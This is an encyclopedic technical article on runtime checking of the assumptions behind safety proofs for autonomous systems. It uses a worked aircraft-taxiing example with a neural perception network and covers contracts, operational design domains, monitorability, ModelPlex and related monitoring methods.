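# Runtime checking of verification assumptions and operational design domain boundaries

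## What a compositional safety proof assumes

Runtime checking of verification assumptions means testing, while an autonomous system operates, whether the conditions its safety proof depends on still hold. Engineers prove properties of self-driving cars, drones and aircraft before they enter service. Every such proof depends on assumptions, which are conditions on the environment, the dynamics, the sensors or another component. Examples are that the brakes respond as modelled, that no snow is falling, and that a camera-based position estimate is off by no more than a metre. When an assumption fails during operation, the theorem remains true but no longer applies to the machine.

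Many assumptions concern weather, place and lighting. A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions it is designed to operate in, and part of runtime checking is detecting when the system has left that domain.

Proofs about systems that contain neural networks are usually compositional. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls it generally intractable to build and verify one faithful model of such a system as a whole, so engineers verify the parts separately and then show that the partial results fit together.

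### Contracts

The parts fit together through contracts. A contract pairs an assumption A with a guarantee G, and the component delivers the guarantee if the assumption holds. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (2007) set out an early version of the theory, and Benveniste, Damm and colleagues wrote a monograph on it, *Contracts for System Design* (2018). In *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026), a valid implementation satisfies "A implies G" and a valid environment satisfies A. A component can therefore behave in any way when A is false and still satisfy its contract.

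Take an invented example. An aircraft taxis at 5 m/s and steers by a camera that delivers 10 frames a second. It is safe as long as it stays within 10 m of the centreline. A neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways position from each frame, and a controller steers on that estimate. There are two contracts:

- Perception: in daylight, on a dry, marked surface, the position error is at most 1 m.
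- Controller: from a start within 3 m of the centreline, and with a position error of at most 1 m, the aircraft stays within 5 m.

The numbers are made up, but the setting is a common research benchmark, a network called TaxiNet. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) says the network estimates an aircraft's offset from the centreline and its heading error from a wing-mounted camera, and cites a Boeing requirement to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) models a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 m/s, and *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) counts any offset above 8 m or heading error above 35 degrees as failure. The perception half is the more fragile one. When *SAVER* (2024) added random noise to every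 pixel and started the aircraft 5 m off the centreline, the analysis could not confirm a 90% likelihood that the aircraft would be within 1 m of the centreline after 100 m.

### How contracts compose

Write the two contracts as (A, G) and (A′, G′). Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Pacti*, a tool for computing with contracts, state the standard composition as follows, where ¬ means "not":

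- Assumption: (A and A′), or (A and ¬G), or (A′ and ¬G′).
- Guarantee: (G or ¬A) and (G′ or ¬A′).

The guarantee repeats both implications. The first term of the assumption requires both components' assumptions to hold. Incer and colleagues call the other two terms "failure terms", because they describe a component that did not meet its guarantee even though its assumption held. Correct implementations never behave this way, so including the failure terms has no drawback.

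This form still lists A′ in full, although the first component may guarantee much of it. A theorem in the same paper shows that if A, G and some condition A″ together imply A′, the composed system satisfies a simpler contract. That contract assumes A and A″, and its guarantee can be anything that follows from G and G′ together. For the aircraft, A′ consists of the start within 3 m and the error bound. Perception guarantees the error bound, so A″ needs only the start. The composed contract therefore guarantees that the aircraft stays within 5 m if it starts within 3 m, in daylight, on a dry, marked surface.

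The composed assumption no longer includes the 1 m error bound, which is convenient for the proof but can mislead anyone designing a runtime check. Checking daylight, dryness, markings and starting position covers the composed assumption completely, but the proof applies to the aircraft only if the network also satisfies its contract. If the network's reading is wrong by 3 m on a bright, dry day, all the listed conditions hold but the proof no longer guarantees that the aircraft is safe.

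In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) base a safety proof on two conditions. Both refer to a perception contract, which assigns a set of possible estimates to each true state. *Conformance* requires the network's output to fall in that set for every state in a chosen safe region and every environment considered. *Correctness* requires the controller to keep the system in the region when given any estimate from the set. Together they give safety by induction, because a state in the region yields an estimate in the set, which yields a next state in the region. Program analysis can establish correctness, but the evidence for conformance comes from tests against data because of how a real perception pipeline depends on light and weather.

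This weakness shows up in Miao and colleagues' results. They took 45 simulated car-following scenarios in which the perception-based system had violated safety, and added a correction based on a contract learned from data. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them. They tentatively attribute the other 12 to failures of conformance.

Conditions on sensors can also be much narrower than "good weather". In the emergency-braking example in *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), a radar has a guaranteed error bound only if the car ahead is wide enough, and a laser sensor only if no rain or snow blocks the beam. A third sensor, a camera with a learned model, has no guarantee at all. The perception system outputs the median of the three readings, so when both conditions hold, the output is accurate whatever the camera reports. When either condition fails, the proof no longer applies,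 and *ScenicProver* relies on testing instead.

### The kinds of assumption

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) states that a real system satisfies its operational guarantee if the model and its design-time data satisfy an abstract guarantee, and the assumption holds between that model and the real system in its real environment. Only the second condition connects the proof to the real system.

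*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) defines an assumption as a restriction on three unknowns: the initial state, the dynamics, and the measurement model, which maps the true state to what the system observes. An assumption is *sufficient* for a safety property if verification succeeds under it. Two more kinds of assumption should be listed separately: the operating conditions and the sampling assumption behind any statistical claim.

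| Kind | In the taxiing example | One way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | The aircraft starts within 3 m of the centreline | It turns onto the taxiway 4 m off |
| Dynamics | Steering and speed change the position as modelled | A crosswind pushes the aircraft sideways |
| Observation model | The position error is at most 1 m | Dirt on the lens shifts the estimate |
| Operating conditions | Daylight, dry surface, visible markings | Dusk, rain or worn paint |
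| Sampling | Frames in service resemble the test frames statistically | The airport resurfaces the taxiway |

The dynamics row summarises an explicit formula. In the 2021 TaxiNet study, the sideways position p changes by vΔt sin θ over a time step Δt, where v is the speed and θ is the heading error. At 5 m/s and 10 frames a second, that is 0.5 sin θ metres per frame.

The operating-conditions row is a design choice. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) includes taxiing on a wet runway at dusk in its aircraft's intended context, but either condition alone would put the invented aircraft outside its ODD. The paper also lists obscured centreline markings as one cause of drifting off the line.

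A guarantee that comes from tests depends on assumptions about sampling. For instance, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, learned from data a set that contains the true value with high probability, and used it to land a quadcopter. That probability applies to future inputs only if they come from the same distribution as the data. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call this the closed-world assumption. Training a model on daytime images and deploying it at night violates this assumption.

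Composition also weakens statistical claims. Vin and colleagues show that if two contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, their composition holds with probability at least p₁ + p₂ − 1, so two claims of 99% give one of 98%. Their test-based bounds apply to the simulated system, and they do not establish whether the bounds hold for the real one. Whether a probability applies to each frame or to a whole run matters even more than the loss from composition. The controller proof, as stated, needs the taxiing network's 1 m bound to hold on every frame. Suppose tests supported that bound for 99.9% of frames. Five minutes of taxiing is 3,000 frames, so about three would exceed the bound on average. If errors were independent, the chance of a run with none would be only about 5%, though errors on consecutive frames rarely are independent.

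Li and colleagues found that published safety claims commonly leave the reliability of perception implicit. They extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024 and labelled them by kind. Assumptions about models made up 53.8% of the labels, and those about sensing and perception made up 8.5%. They acknowledge that their broad "abstraction" label may have absorbed some sensing assumptions, so the true share of sensing assumptions could be higher.

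Not every assumption matters at every moment. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, a position paper by Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, lists six assumptions behind a safety proof for an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. One is that the detector never overlooks an obstacle. Once the detector has found one, that assumption is temporarily irrelevant, and the accuracy of the measured distance starts to matter. A violated assumption therefore means that the proof no longer guarantees the mission's safety, not necessarily that the mission is in danger.

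### How long the aircraft can wait for an alarm

A monitor is a program that reads observations during operation and reports whether an assumption holds, or the probability that it holds. After an alarm, a fallback takes over, which for the aircraft is braking to a stop. The detection delay is the time from the start of a violation to the alarm. The delay budget is the longest detection delay after which the fallback can still keep the system safe.

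The budget can be calculated for the taxiing example. Until the violation begins, the proof holds and the aircraft is within 5 m of the centreline. The safety limit is 10 m, so at least 5 m of margin remains. From then on, the camera estimate could be anything, and the controller may steer steadily towards the edge. However, a heading limiter that does not use the camera holds the sine of the heading error to at most 0.2 (about 11.5 degrees), which caps the sideways speed at 1 m/s when the aircraft is taxiing at 5 m/s.

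Braking at 2.5 m/s² takes 2 s and covers 5 m along the direction of travel. At most a fifth of that is sideways, so braking adds at most 1 m of drift. That leaves 4 m of the 5 m margin for drift before the alarm. Drifting 4 m at 1 m/s takes 4 s, or 40 frames.

In general, the budget is the margin minus the drift during the fallback, all divided by the worst sideways speed before the fallback. Without the heading limiter, the worst case is an aircraft heading straight for the edge at 5 m/s. Its braking distance alone is 5 m, so the budget is zero. The budget also assumes that the limiter has a correct heading reference, that the brakes act at once, and that the surface gives enough grip for 2.5 m/s². The grip assumption is doubtful if the violated assumption was that the surface is dry.

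A false alarm is an alarm raised when the event monitored for is absent, and a miss is the lack of an alarm when that event is present. Neither term has a meaning until the event is specified. Suppose the aircraft rolls onto a wet patch and an alarm sounds, but the network's position error never exceeds 1 m. The alarm is correct if the event is an assumption violation, because the surface is not dry, but false if the event is a perception error. Now suppose reflections push the error to 3 m for two frames and the aircraft hardly moves off its line. An alarm is then correct if the event is a perception error but false if it is an unsafe outcome. A monitor can also raise a correct alarm too late. One that needs 50 frames to detect a violation may catch every violation and still let the aircraft drift 5 m before braking and further during braking, leaving it 11 m from the centreline.

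### Three regions of input space

Much confusion about monitors comes from treating three sets of inputs as one. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) separates them for a network that finds the runway during landing. The first is the set of images that comply with the ODD. The second is the set of inputs likely to come from the training distribution; the rest are out-of-distribution (OOD). The third is the model's scope, which *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines as the set of inputs on which the particular trained model is correct. For the taxiing network, "correct" would mean an error of at most 1 m.

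None of these sets has to contain another. Dario and colleagues draw the training distribution inside the ODD, since regulators recommend collecting data to represent it, but they note that the two are in theory unrelated. For the taxiing aircraft:

- A dry, marked taxiway of pale concrete in daylight is inside the ODD, and outside the training distribution if every training image showed dark asphalt.
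- A wet taxiway is outside the ODD, and inside the training distribution if someone left rainy-day images in the training set.
- An ordinary sunny frame can be inside both and still outside the scope, because the network happens to read it 3 m wrong.

The last case is common. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that even training sets often contain examples that the trained classifier gets wrong. The reverse, an out-of-distribution image that the network classifies correctly, is also common. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of a standard ten-class photo dataset in steps, and one network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Whether the images at 80.4% already count as out-of-distribution is debatable, but four in five of them were still within the model's scope. A monitor that rejected them all would reduce availability, and most of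 its alarms about perception error would be false. Accepting a familiar-looking image that the network misclassifies reduces safety instead.

The terminology is not settled. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) calls an input out of model scope when the network's internal representation lacks the features on which its output normally relies. That is a plausible warning sign that a program can check for during operation. However, a contract bounds the error of the output, so a safety proof needs the definition based on wrong outputs.

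In these terms, the perception contract is a strong claim that every input inside the ODD is also inside the model's scope. The training distribution is not part of this claim and matters only for the evidence, since engineers tested the network on samples from some distribution. A flawless ODD monitor would therefore raise no alarm on the sunny frame where the network's estimate is off by 3 m, and if the error persists, the 40 frames have already begun.

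## Which assumptions can be checked during a single run

A delay budget of 40 frames is useful only if a program can detect that the assumption has been violated. Detection depends on the assumption's logical form and on whether the sensors observe the relevant quantities. Runtime verification, the field that checks running systems against formally stated properties, has an exact theory of how logical form affects detection and several methods for handling missing observations.

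### Three verdicts

A monitor sees only the part of a run that has already happened, whereas an assumption such as "the surface is always dry" also concerns the future. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, deal with this mismatch by allowing three verdicts. Let u be the observations so far and φ the assumption:

- Violated: no continuation of u satisfies φ.
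- Satisfied: every continuation of u satisfies φ.
- Undecided: some continuations of u satisfy φ and others do not.

"Violated" and "satisfied" are final, because no later observation can change them. "Undecided" may be temporary or permanent.

Suppose for now that a perfect sensor reports whether the surface is dry. The first wet frame refutes the assumption "always dry". After 3,000 dry frames the verdict is still "undecided", because the next frame could be wet. A run can refute any assumption of the form "always p" but never confirm it. The reverse is true of "eventually p". A single glare-free frame confirms "the glare eventually clears", but an hour of glare does not refute it.

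Adding a deadline to an assumption lets a monitor reach either final verdict. For example, it can decide whether "the glare clears within 20 frames" holds after at most 20 frames. The taxiing example already has such a deadline, since its fallback relies on the brakes stopping the aircraft within 2 s. A monitor can refute that assumption only during braking, when the aircraft already depends on it.

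Some assumptions can never be confirmed or refuted during a run. One example is "the glare clears again and again, however long the aircraft taxis", because whatever the camera has seen so far, the glare could still keep clearing or return for good. Such properties are common in practice. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 97 formulas from a collection of frequently used specification patterns, and 43 of the monitors (44 according to another passage of the paper) could only output "undecided". The other 54 monitors were small, with a number of states in the same range as the length of the formula, although in the worst case that number grows doubly exponentially with the length.

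Pnueli and Zaks introduced the term *monitorability* in 2006. They called a property monitorable after a given prefix (the observations so far) if some finite extension of that prefix leads to a final verdict. Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* that later authors defined the term for properties alone, in two ways. The stricter definition requires a final verdict to remain reachable after every prefix, and the weaker one requires this only for some prefix. The property "success comes before any failure, or recovery happens infinitely often" meets only the weaker definition, because an early success confirms it, but after an early failure no finite observation can decide it. Bauer and colleagues use the stricter definition.

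Even the stricter version is too weak for the assumptions of a safety proof. "No failure ever occurs, and success eventually comes" is monitorable, since a failure could refute it at any time. But a run with neither failure nor success also violates it, and no monitor can report that. A safety proof needs assumptions whose violations can all be detected after finitely many observations. Aceto and colleagues prove that a monitor can catch all violations of a property exactly when it is a safety property, meaning that every violating run has a finite prefix after which no continuation can satisfy the property. Havelund and Peled, in a tutorial in Katsaros and Nenzi's conference volume *Runtime Verification* (2023), call these properties "always finitely refutable". From here on, "refutable" means "always finitely refutable".

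A mixed assumption still has a refutable part. *Ain't No Stopping Us Monitoring Now* (2022) shows that two approximations of a property, one refutable and one confirmable, together yield every final verdict a monitor for the property could give. In the example above, the refutable part is "no failure ever occurs".

It can be reasonable to build a proof on assumptions that operation can never confirm. The taxiing proof is an induction over time steps, and its conclusion about the past uses the 1 m error bound only on past frames. If the bound has held so far, the aircraft has been safe so far, and the delay budget covers what happens next.

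A final verdict can also outlast the condition that caused it. One wet patch refutes "always dry" for the rest of the run, even if the aircraft is back on dry tarmac a second later. Aceto and colleagues describe an alternative in which a monitor may also answer "currently satisfied" or "currently violated" and later change its answer. Such a monitor can report on every property, but it will never reach a final verdict on some of them.

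### Values that no sensor supplies

So far the monitor could observe p directly. The 1 m error bound also has the refutable form "always p", but here p compares the network's estimate with the true position, which the camera is used to estimate. A monitor that has only the estimates will always return "undecided", because any sequence of estimates is compatible with both a true path that matches it exactly and one that is 3 m away.

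When some values are hidden, a monitor has to account for every run that could have produced its observations. It can report a violation only if the assumption fails in all of these candidate runs. Removing a sensor adds candidates and makes final verdicts rarer, while knowledge about the system rules some out.

Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2019) developed this idea as *assumption-based runtime verification*. Runtime verification usually treats the system as a black box and assumes full observability. They point out that engineers almost always know something about the system, for example from design models, and they give that knowledge to the monitor. They call it an assumption, but "system knowledge" is clearer here because the monitor uses it without checking it.

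In the taxiing example, the heading limiter provides such knowledge by capping sideways movement at 0.1 m per frame. This lets a monitor keep an interval of possible true positions. At each new frame, the monitor widens the interval by 0.1 m on both sides, then keeps only the part within 1 m of the new estimate. If nothing is left, no path satisfies both the limiter's cap and the error bound. Suppose the estimate is 0 m in one frame and 2.2 m in the next. The first estimate allows positions from −1 to 1 m, which the monitor widens to −1.1 to 1.1 m. The second allows only 1.2 to 3.2 m. These intervals don't overlap, so the monitor reports "violated" even though no sensor measured the position.

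This monitor does not detect slower failures. If the aircraft rolls straight along the centreline while the estimate shifts sideways by 0.1 m per frame from 0 m, the error reaches 3 m after 30 frames. The verdict stays "undecided" because an aircraft drifting as fast as the limiter allows could have produced the same estimates.

If the monitor also has the heading reference, and that reference is exact, it can rule out sideways movement of the aircraft. All the estimates must then lie within 1 m of a single position, so no two may differ by more than 2 m. The error first exceeds 1 m at frame 11, and two estimates first differ by more than 2 m at frame 21. Detection therefore takes 10 frames, or 1 s, well within the 4 s budget. The monitor would still miss a constant error of 3 m that was present from the first frame, because an aircraft that really started 3 m off the centreline would produce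 the same readings.

*Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) extends the method to systems with real-time constraints, where both the values and the times of observations are uncertain. In its experiments, knowledge of the system made earlier verdicts possible, as well as verdicts about events that no sensor observes.

Memory could be a problem because the monitor must account for every past observation. In *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions*, Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez (2022) represent the property as a formula and solve it again as each observation arrives. The set of formulas keeps growing in general, but for some domains, including Boolean values and linear algebra, they found ways to prune it so that constant memory is enough. The limiter-based monitor above is a very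 simple case, since the two ends of an interval summarise the whole history.

*Monitorability under Assumptions* (Henzinger and Saraç, 2020) studies how system knowledge can change whether a property is monitorable. Without such knowledge, no finite observation can confirm or refute "the camera sees the centreline again and again". If engineers know that a camera that loses the line never finds it again, the first frame without a line refutes the property. Knowledge can also make a monitorable property unmonitorable. "The aircraft stops, or the camera sees the centreline again and again" is monitorable because a stop would confirm it at any time. If engineers know that the aircraft will not stop, no remaining event can produce a verdict.

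These verdicts are reliable only if the knowledge used to reach them is correct. If the heading limiter fails and the aircraft actually jumps sideways, the monitor reports a violated error bound even though the camera is working perfectly. Some premise of the safety argument is indeed false, but the alarm identifies the wrong one. For the same reason, a monitor cannot test a premise that its own checks rely on.

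When knowledge of the system is still not enough to decide whether an assumption holds, a monitor can report a probability instead. In the framework of Ruchkin and colleagues, the monitor estimates the probability that the observations came from a system in which the assumption holds. This helps only if the observations carry some information about the assumption, because no monitor can distinguish two conditions that produce identical readings on every sensor.

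### Assumptions about the start

The assumption "the aircraft starts within 3 m of the centreline" concerns a single moment, so a perfect position sensor could check it immediately. The camera's estimates contain errors, so the verdict may come later. Suppose the first estimate is 3.5 m and the error is at most 1 m. The aircraft then started between 2.5 and 4.5 m from the line, and the verdict is "undecided". Twenty frames (2 s) later, the estimate is 4.4 m, and the heading record shows that the aircraft has moved 0.3 m outwards since the start. Subtracting this movement and allowing for the 1 m error gives a starting position between 3.1 and 5.1 m. Only starts between 3.1 and 4.5 m fit both estimates, so the verdict changes to "violated".

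A bad start has worse consequences than a wet patch halfway along the taxiway, which leaves the guarantee intact for the part of the run before it. After a bad start, the controller's guarantee never applies to the run, and neither does the 4 s budget, because its calculation began with an aircraft known to be within 5 m of the centreline.

### Claims about all inputs, pairs of runs and probabilities

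Some proofs rely on properties of the network as a mathematical function. A Lipschitz bound L means that the outputs for any two images differ by at most L times the distance between the images. A robustness claim means that a sufficiently small change to an image never shifts the output by more than a set amount. Both properties cover all possible images, but five minutes of taxiing supplies only 3,000, so a single run cannot confirm either.

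A monitor can test a bound on how much the network's output changes when its input image changes slightly. It can compare each frame with the previous one, or slightly perturb the current frame and run the network again. A single pair of images that breaks the bound refutes it, but passing these tests does not show that the bound holds for other images. This limitation matters less because the safety of the current run depends only on the images the network receives. Engineers can also try to prove the bound beforehand, since the network's weights do not change during operation.

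Claims about pairs of runs are harder to test. Suppose a proof assumed that two aircraft starting 1 m apart in the same conditions never end up more than 2 m apart. A single run contains only one of the two aircraft, so it cannot contradict the assumption. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) describe *hyperproperties*, which relate several executions, and credit Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner, among others, with techniques for monitoring them. For the taxiing aircraft, the other run would have to come from recorded data or a simulator.

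A single run can provide evidence against a probabilistic assumption but cannot refute it. Suppose the assumption is that each frame exceeds the 1 m bound with a probability of at most 0.001, independently of the other frames. At exactly 0.001, a five-minute run has three such frames on average, and only about one run in 1,000 has ten or more. Seeing ten or more would therefore be strong evidence against the assumption, but it could still happen if the assumption were true. Restating the assumption as a long-run frequency does not make it refutable, because no finite number of bad frames contradicts a claim about the long run.

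To detect a violation of the stated probability, a monitor can at best set a threshold and accept a known rate of false alarms. Sequential tests do this for data that arrives one frame at a time. However, counting the frames with an error above 1 m requires the true position, so a test in service usually has to use something the aircraft can observe, such as the statistics of the images.

### Assumptions nobody wrote down

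A monitor can check only stated conditions. The two taxiing contracts do not require the camera to be mounted at the same angle as when engineers collected the training data, or the taxiway to have only one painted line. If either condition fails, the network may steer the aircraft using a wrong position, and a monitor of the listed operating conditions would not raise an alert.

The survey by Li and colleagues suggests that such gaps are common. A general check that the aircraft moves as the model predicts can catch some of the consequences, even when no listed assumption explains the mismatch. Because this check detects effects, it may come too late, and it does little to show which assumption engineers forgot.

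### The taxiing assumptions sorted by checkability

Many assumptions can be checked only through a proxy, an observable quantity that usually, but not always, changes when the assumption fails. For example, a rain sensor's reading is a proxy for whether the surface is dry. The sensor misses a puddle left by yesterday's rain, and it raises a false alarm when the first drops evaporate on warm tarmac.

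In the taxiing example, speed and heading are easy to check, but the error bound that the controller proof depends on can be checked mainly through proxies. Marking an entry "refutable" also assumes that the named sensor is accurate to within a known tolerance.

| Assumption | Checkability | What a monitor can use |
|---|---|---|
| Speed is at most 5 m/s | Refutable | Wheel-speed sensor |
| Sine of the heading error is at most 0.2 | Refutable | Heading reference independent of the camera |
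| Daylight | Refutable, once the ODD defines it by a number | Light sensor, or clock and location |
| Brakes deliver 2.5 m/s² | Refutable, but only during braking | Wheel-speed sensor |
| Start within 3 m of the centreline | Refutable, possibly late, and only if the 1 m error bound holds | Position estimates and heading record |
| Frames in service resemble the test frames statistically | Testable at an error rate | Statistics of recent images |
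| Position error is at most 1 m | Proxy only, except for errors that contradict the known motion | Consistency of successive estimates |
| Dry surface | Proxy only | Rain sensor, weather report, appearance of the surface |
| Visible markings | Proxy only | Contrast of the line in the image |
| Lipschitz bound over all images | Uncheckable as a whole | Tests on the frames received |
| Conditions nobody wrote down | Uncheckable | At most, unexplained deviations from the predicted motion |

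## Monitors derived from the proof itself

An engineer who lists a proof's assumptions by hand can forget one or write a check that is slightly too weak. A program can instead derive the checks from the verified model, which contains the conditions its proof depends on. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes such a method. The method needs a model of the whole control loop, including the controller's choices and the differential equations of the physics, and a proof that every run of the model from a permitted starting state is safe.

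### From a verified model to arithmetic

Their running example is a water tank. At least once every ε seconds, a controller measures the level x and sets a flow f of at most 1 litre per second in or out. The tank must never rise above the level m. The model is safe because it allows only flows up to (m − x)/ε, which cannot overfill the tank before the next measurement. ModelPlex turns this model into a monitor in four steps:

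1. Ask whether some run of the model leads from one measured state to the next. A plus sign marks the values in the later state, so x⁺ is the new level.
2. Remove the loop. The model repeats one control cycle indefinitely, but it is enough to ask whether a single cycle explains the change.
3. Take the cycle apart. The controller's free choice becomes "there is a flow f within the limits". The solved differential equation becomes "there is a duration T after which the level is x + fT", with the added condition that the level was never negative on the way.
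4. Eliminate the quantifiers, which are the phrases "there is" and "for all". The recorded flow f⁺ and elapsed time t⁺ replace some of the unknowns. An algorithm called quantifier elimination removes the rest by finding an equivalent formula without quantifiers.

The result is plain arithmetic:

- −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε
- x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺
- 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε, x ≥ 0 and x⁺ ≥ 0

A theorem prover carries out these steps before the system enters service and proves that if the arithmetic formula holds, the answer to the original question is "yes". Doing this work in advance keeps the monitor fast, because deciding whether such a formula holds for all values can take doubly exponential time, while evaluating it for one set of readings takes time proportional to its length. To handle rounding errors, the monitor computes with intervals that contain the exact values, which can make it stricter but never more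 lenient.

Mitsch and Platzer point out that even in this small example, someone reading the model might mistakenly write t⁺ = 0, because the program resets its clock to zero in each cycle, or might check that the level is non-negative only at the end. They also prove that the synthesis always succeeds for models that have no nested loops and whose differential equations have suitable solutions, provided any disturbance is a constant added to the dynamics. Their case studies include cruise control, a train control system and a ground robot.

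A simpler monitor would check the safety condition itself, here x ≤ m. It would raise its alarm when the tank had already overflowed.

### What a passing check guarantees

The central theorem of ModelPlex guarantees that the current state is safe if the model is proved safe, the first state satisfies the proof's starting condition, and every pair of successive states so far passes the check. The current state then also satisfies the proof's invariant, a condition that each cycle of the model preserves, so the next cycle begins in a state the proof covers.

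This guarantee covers only the states sampled so far, not the moments between samples. It extends to the next state only if the next cycle also fits the model. The theorem also assumes that the readings are the true values and that quantities the model treats as fixed, such as the tank's maximum level, do not change.

A *controller monitor* checks each command before it reaches the actuators and replaces any forbidden command with one already proved safe. A *prediction monitor* checks whether any state reachable before the next cycle could break the invariant if the physics deviates from the model by up to a stated bound.

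Suppose the taxiing proof uses the invariant "within 5 m of the centreline" and the controller can choose a new heading in every frame. With the aircraft 4.9 m out, the controller picks the steepest outward heading the limiter allows. The ideal model predicts at most 5.0 m in the next frame, so the controller monitor accepts the command. If the deviation bound includes a crosswind that adds 0.5 m/s, the aircraft could reach 5.05 m, so the prediction monitor rejects the command. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that no guarantee is possible without some bound on the deviation, because physical behaviour that can differ from the model without limit can defeat any controller.

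Mitsch and Platzer's follow-up paper, *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018), adds theorems about the fallback for two cases. If the controller issues a bad command, the fallback can discard it before it has any physical effect, and the invariant still holds. If the physics deviates from the model, the invariant still holds provided the fallback takes over from the last state that passed the check.

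The second condition is hard to meet because the monitor detects a physical deviation only through its effects, after that state has passed. A real system therefore needs spare margin, which for the aircraft is the 4 s delay budget. Both theorems also require the physics to follow the model once the fallback acts, which might not happen when braking on a wet surface.

### Noisy sensors and the 2.1 m jump

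The equation x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ almost never holds exactly for real measurements, so a monitor built from the ideal model would trigger the fallback far too often. The solution is to add the expected errors to the model and prove it safe again. In the tank model, the measured level may then differ from the true level by up to u. The monitor tolerates this difference, but the controller has to be more cautious and act as if the level were u higher than measured.

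The 2018 paper develops this approach for systems whose most important variables cannot be measured. The monitor must draw conclusions about them from the behaviour of other variables, and its guarantee must apply to the true values rather than the measured ones.

The taxiing aircraft is such a system. Call its true positions in two successive frames p and p⁺, and the network's estimates e and e⁺. With the steering rule left out, the model makes three claims:

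- The aircraft moves at most 0.1 m sideways per frame: |p⁺ − p| ≤ 0.1.
- The first estimate is off by at most 1 m: |e − p| ≤ 1.
- The second estimate is off by at most 1 m: |e⁺ − p⁺| ≤ 1.

The monitor must check whether any p and p⁺ satisfy all three. Eliminating the two unknowns leaves |e⁺ − e| ≤ 2.1. A jump of 2.5 m between frames therefore refutes the assumptions, although it does not show whether the camera or the limiter is at fault. A jump of 1.5 m is compatible with the assumptions, but passing the check does not confirm the error bound, because the first estimate could have been exact and the second 1.5 m wrong.

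Checking only neighbouring frames also discards information when the true state is hidden. For example, estimates of 0, 1.5 and 3 m in three successive frames pass both pairwise checks. But the aircraft can move at most 0.2 m in two frames, so the first and third estimates can differ by at most 2.2 m. They differ by 3 m, so no single path is consistent with all three. The interval monitor from the previous section detects this.

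Estimates k frames apart may differ by up to 2 + 0.1k metres. Suppose the aircraft rolls straight while its estimate starts at 0 m and shifts by 0.15 m per frame. The error first exceeds 1 m at frame 7, and the estimates first contradict the model at frame 41. That delay of 34 frames is just within the budget of 40. A shift of 0.1 m per frame or less never contradicts the model.

Steering makes slow errors harder to detect. If the network's error grows by 0.1 m per frame and the controller keeps the *estimated* position at zero, the aircraft moves 0.1 m per frame in the opposite direction. Starting from the centreline, it reaches the 10 m limit after 100 frames with no suspicious jump in the estimates.

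An exact heading record reveals this failure after the same 10-frame delay as in the previous section, because it shows the aircraft moving sideways while the estimates stay at zero. Other plausibility checks on perception similarly use additional sensors or physics.

### When the model has unknown parameters

Engineers often know the form of a model but not all its parameter values, such as wind strength or tyre grip. ModelGuard is a method that checks during operation whether any allowed values explain the recent observations. If none do, the model is inconsistent with those observations.

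This can be stricter than checking each step separately. Suppose the heading record shows the aircraft pointing straight ahead while a steady crosswind of unknown strength, at most 0.5 m/s, pushes it sideways. The camera estimates its sideways position, to within 1 m, as 0 m at the start, 3.4 m after 3 s and 0 m after 6 s. The aircraft must have moved at least 1.4 m in the first 3 s, so the wind must be at least 0.47 m/s. But after 6 s it ended at most 2 m from where it started, so the wind can be at most 0.33 m/s. No steady wind fits all three estimates, yet a monitor that allowed a different wind in every frame would raise no alarm.

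The alarm could still be false if the monitored event is a perception error, because the wind may have changed direction. The verdict in the example also takes 6 s. A longer window of observations puts tighter limits on the parameters, but it uses up more of the delay budget.

ModelGuard samples parameter values, looking for one that makes the model fit the data. Finding one shows that the model is consistent with the data. If no sampled value works, an untested one still might, so the reliability of a negative result depends on how densely ModelGuard sampled and how sharply the model's predictions can change between samples. Other methods use ModelGuard's output as a measure of confidence instead of a yes-or-no answer.

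### The weakest assumption about a network

The jump check tests whether the estimates are believable, but for safety it is enough that they lead to harmless commands. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) built a monitor on that idea in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*. They left the network out of the analysis and computed which sequences of its outputs keep the rest of the system safe.

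The method starts with a finite-state model of the controller and the aircraft, in which the estimates can take any value at any time. An assumption about the network is the *weakest* one if the closed loop is safe with every perception system that satisfies it and unsafe with every one that violates it. The algorithm first marks the unsafe states as errors. It then works backwards and also marks each state from which the model can reach an error that no new estimate can prevent. Next, it merges the states that are indistinguishable given the observed signals, and treats a merged state as an error if any of its members is one. The sequences that avoid the errors form the assumption.

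A monitor in the aircraft has access to the estimates but not the true position, so Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed an assumption about the estimates alone. This assumption is stricter than one that can refer to the true state, and for some systems no sequence of estimates would be guaranteed safe.

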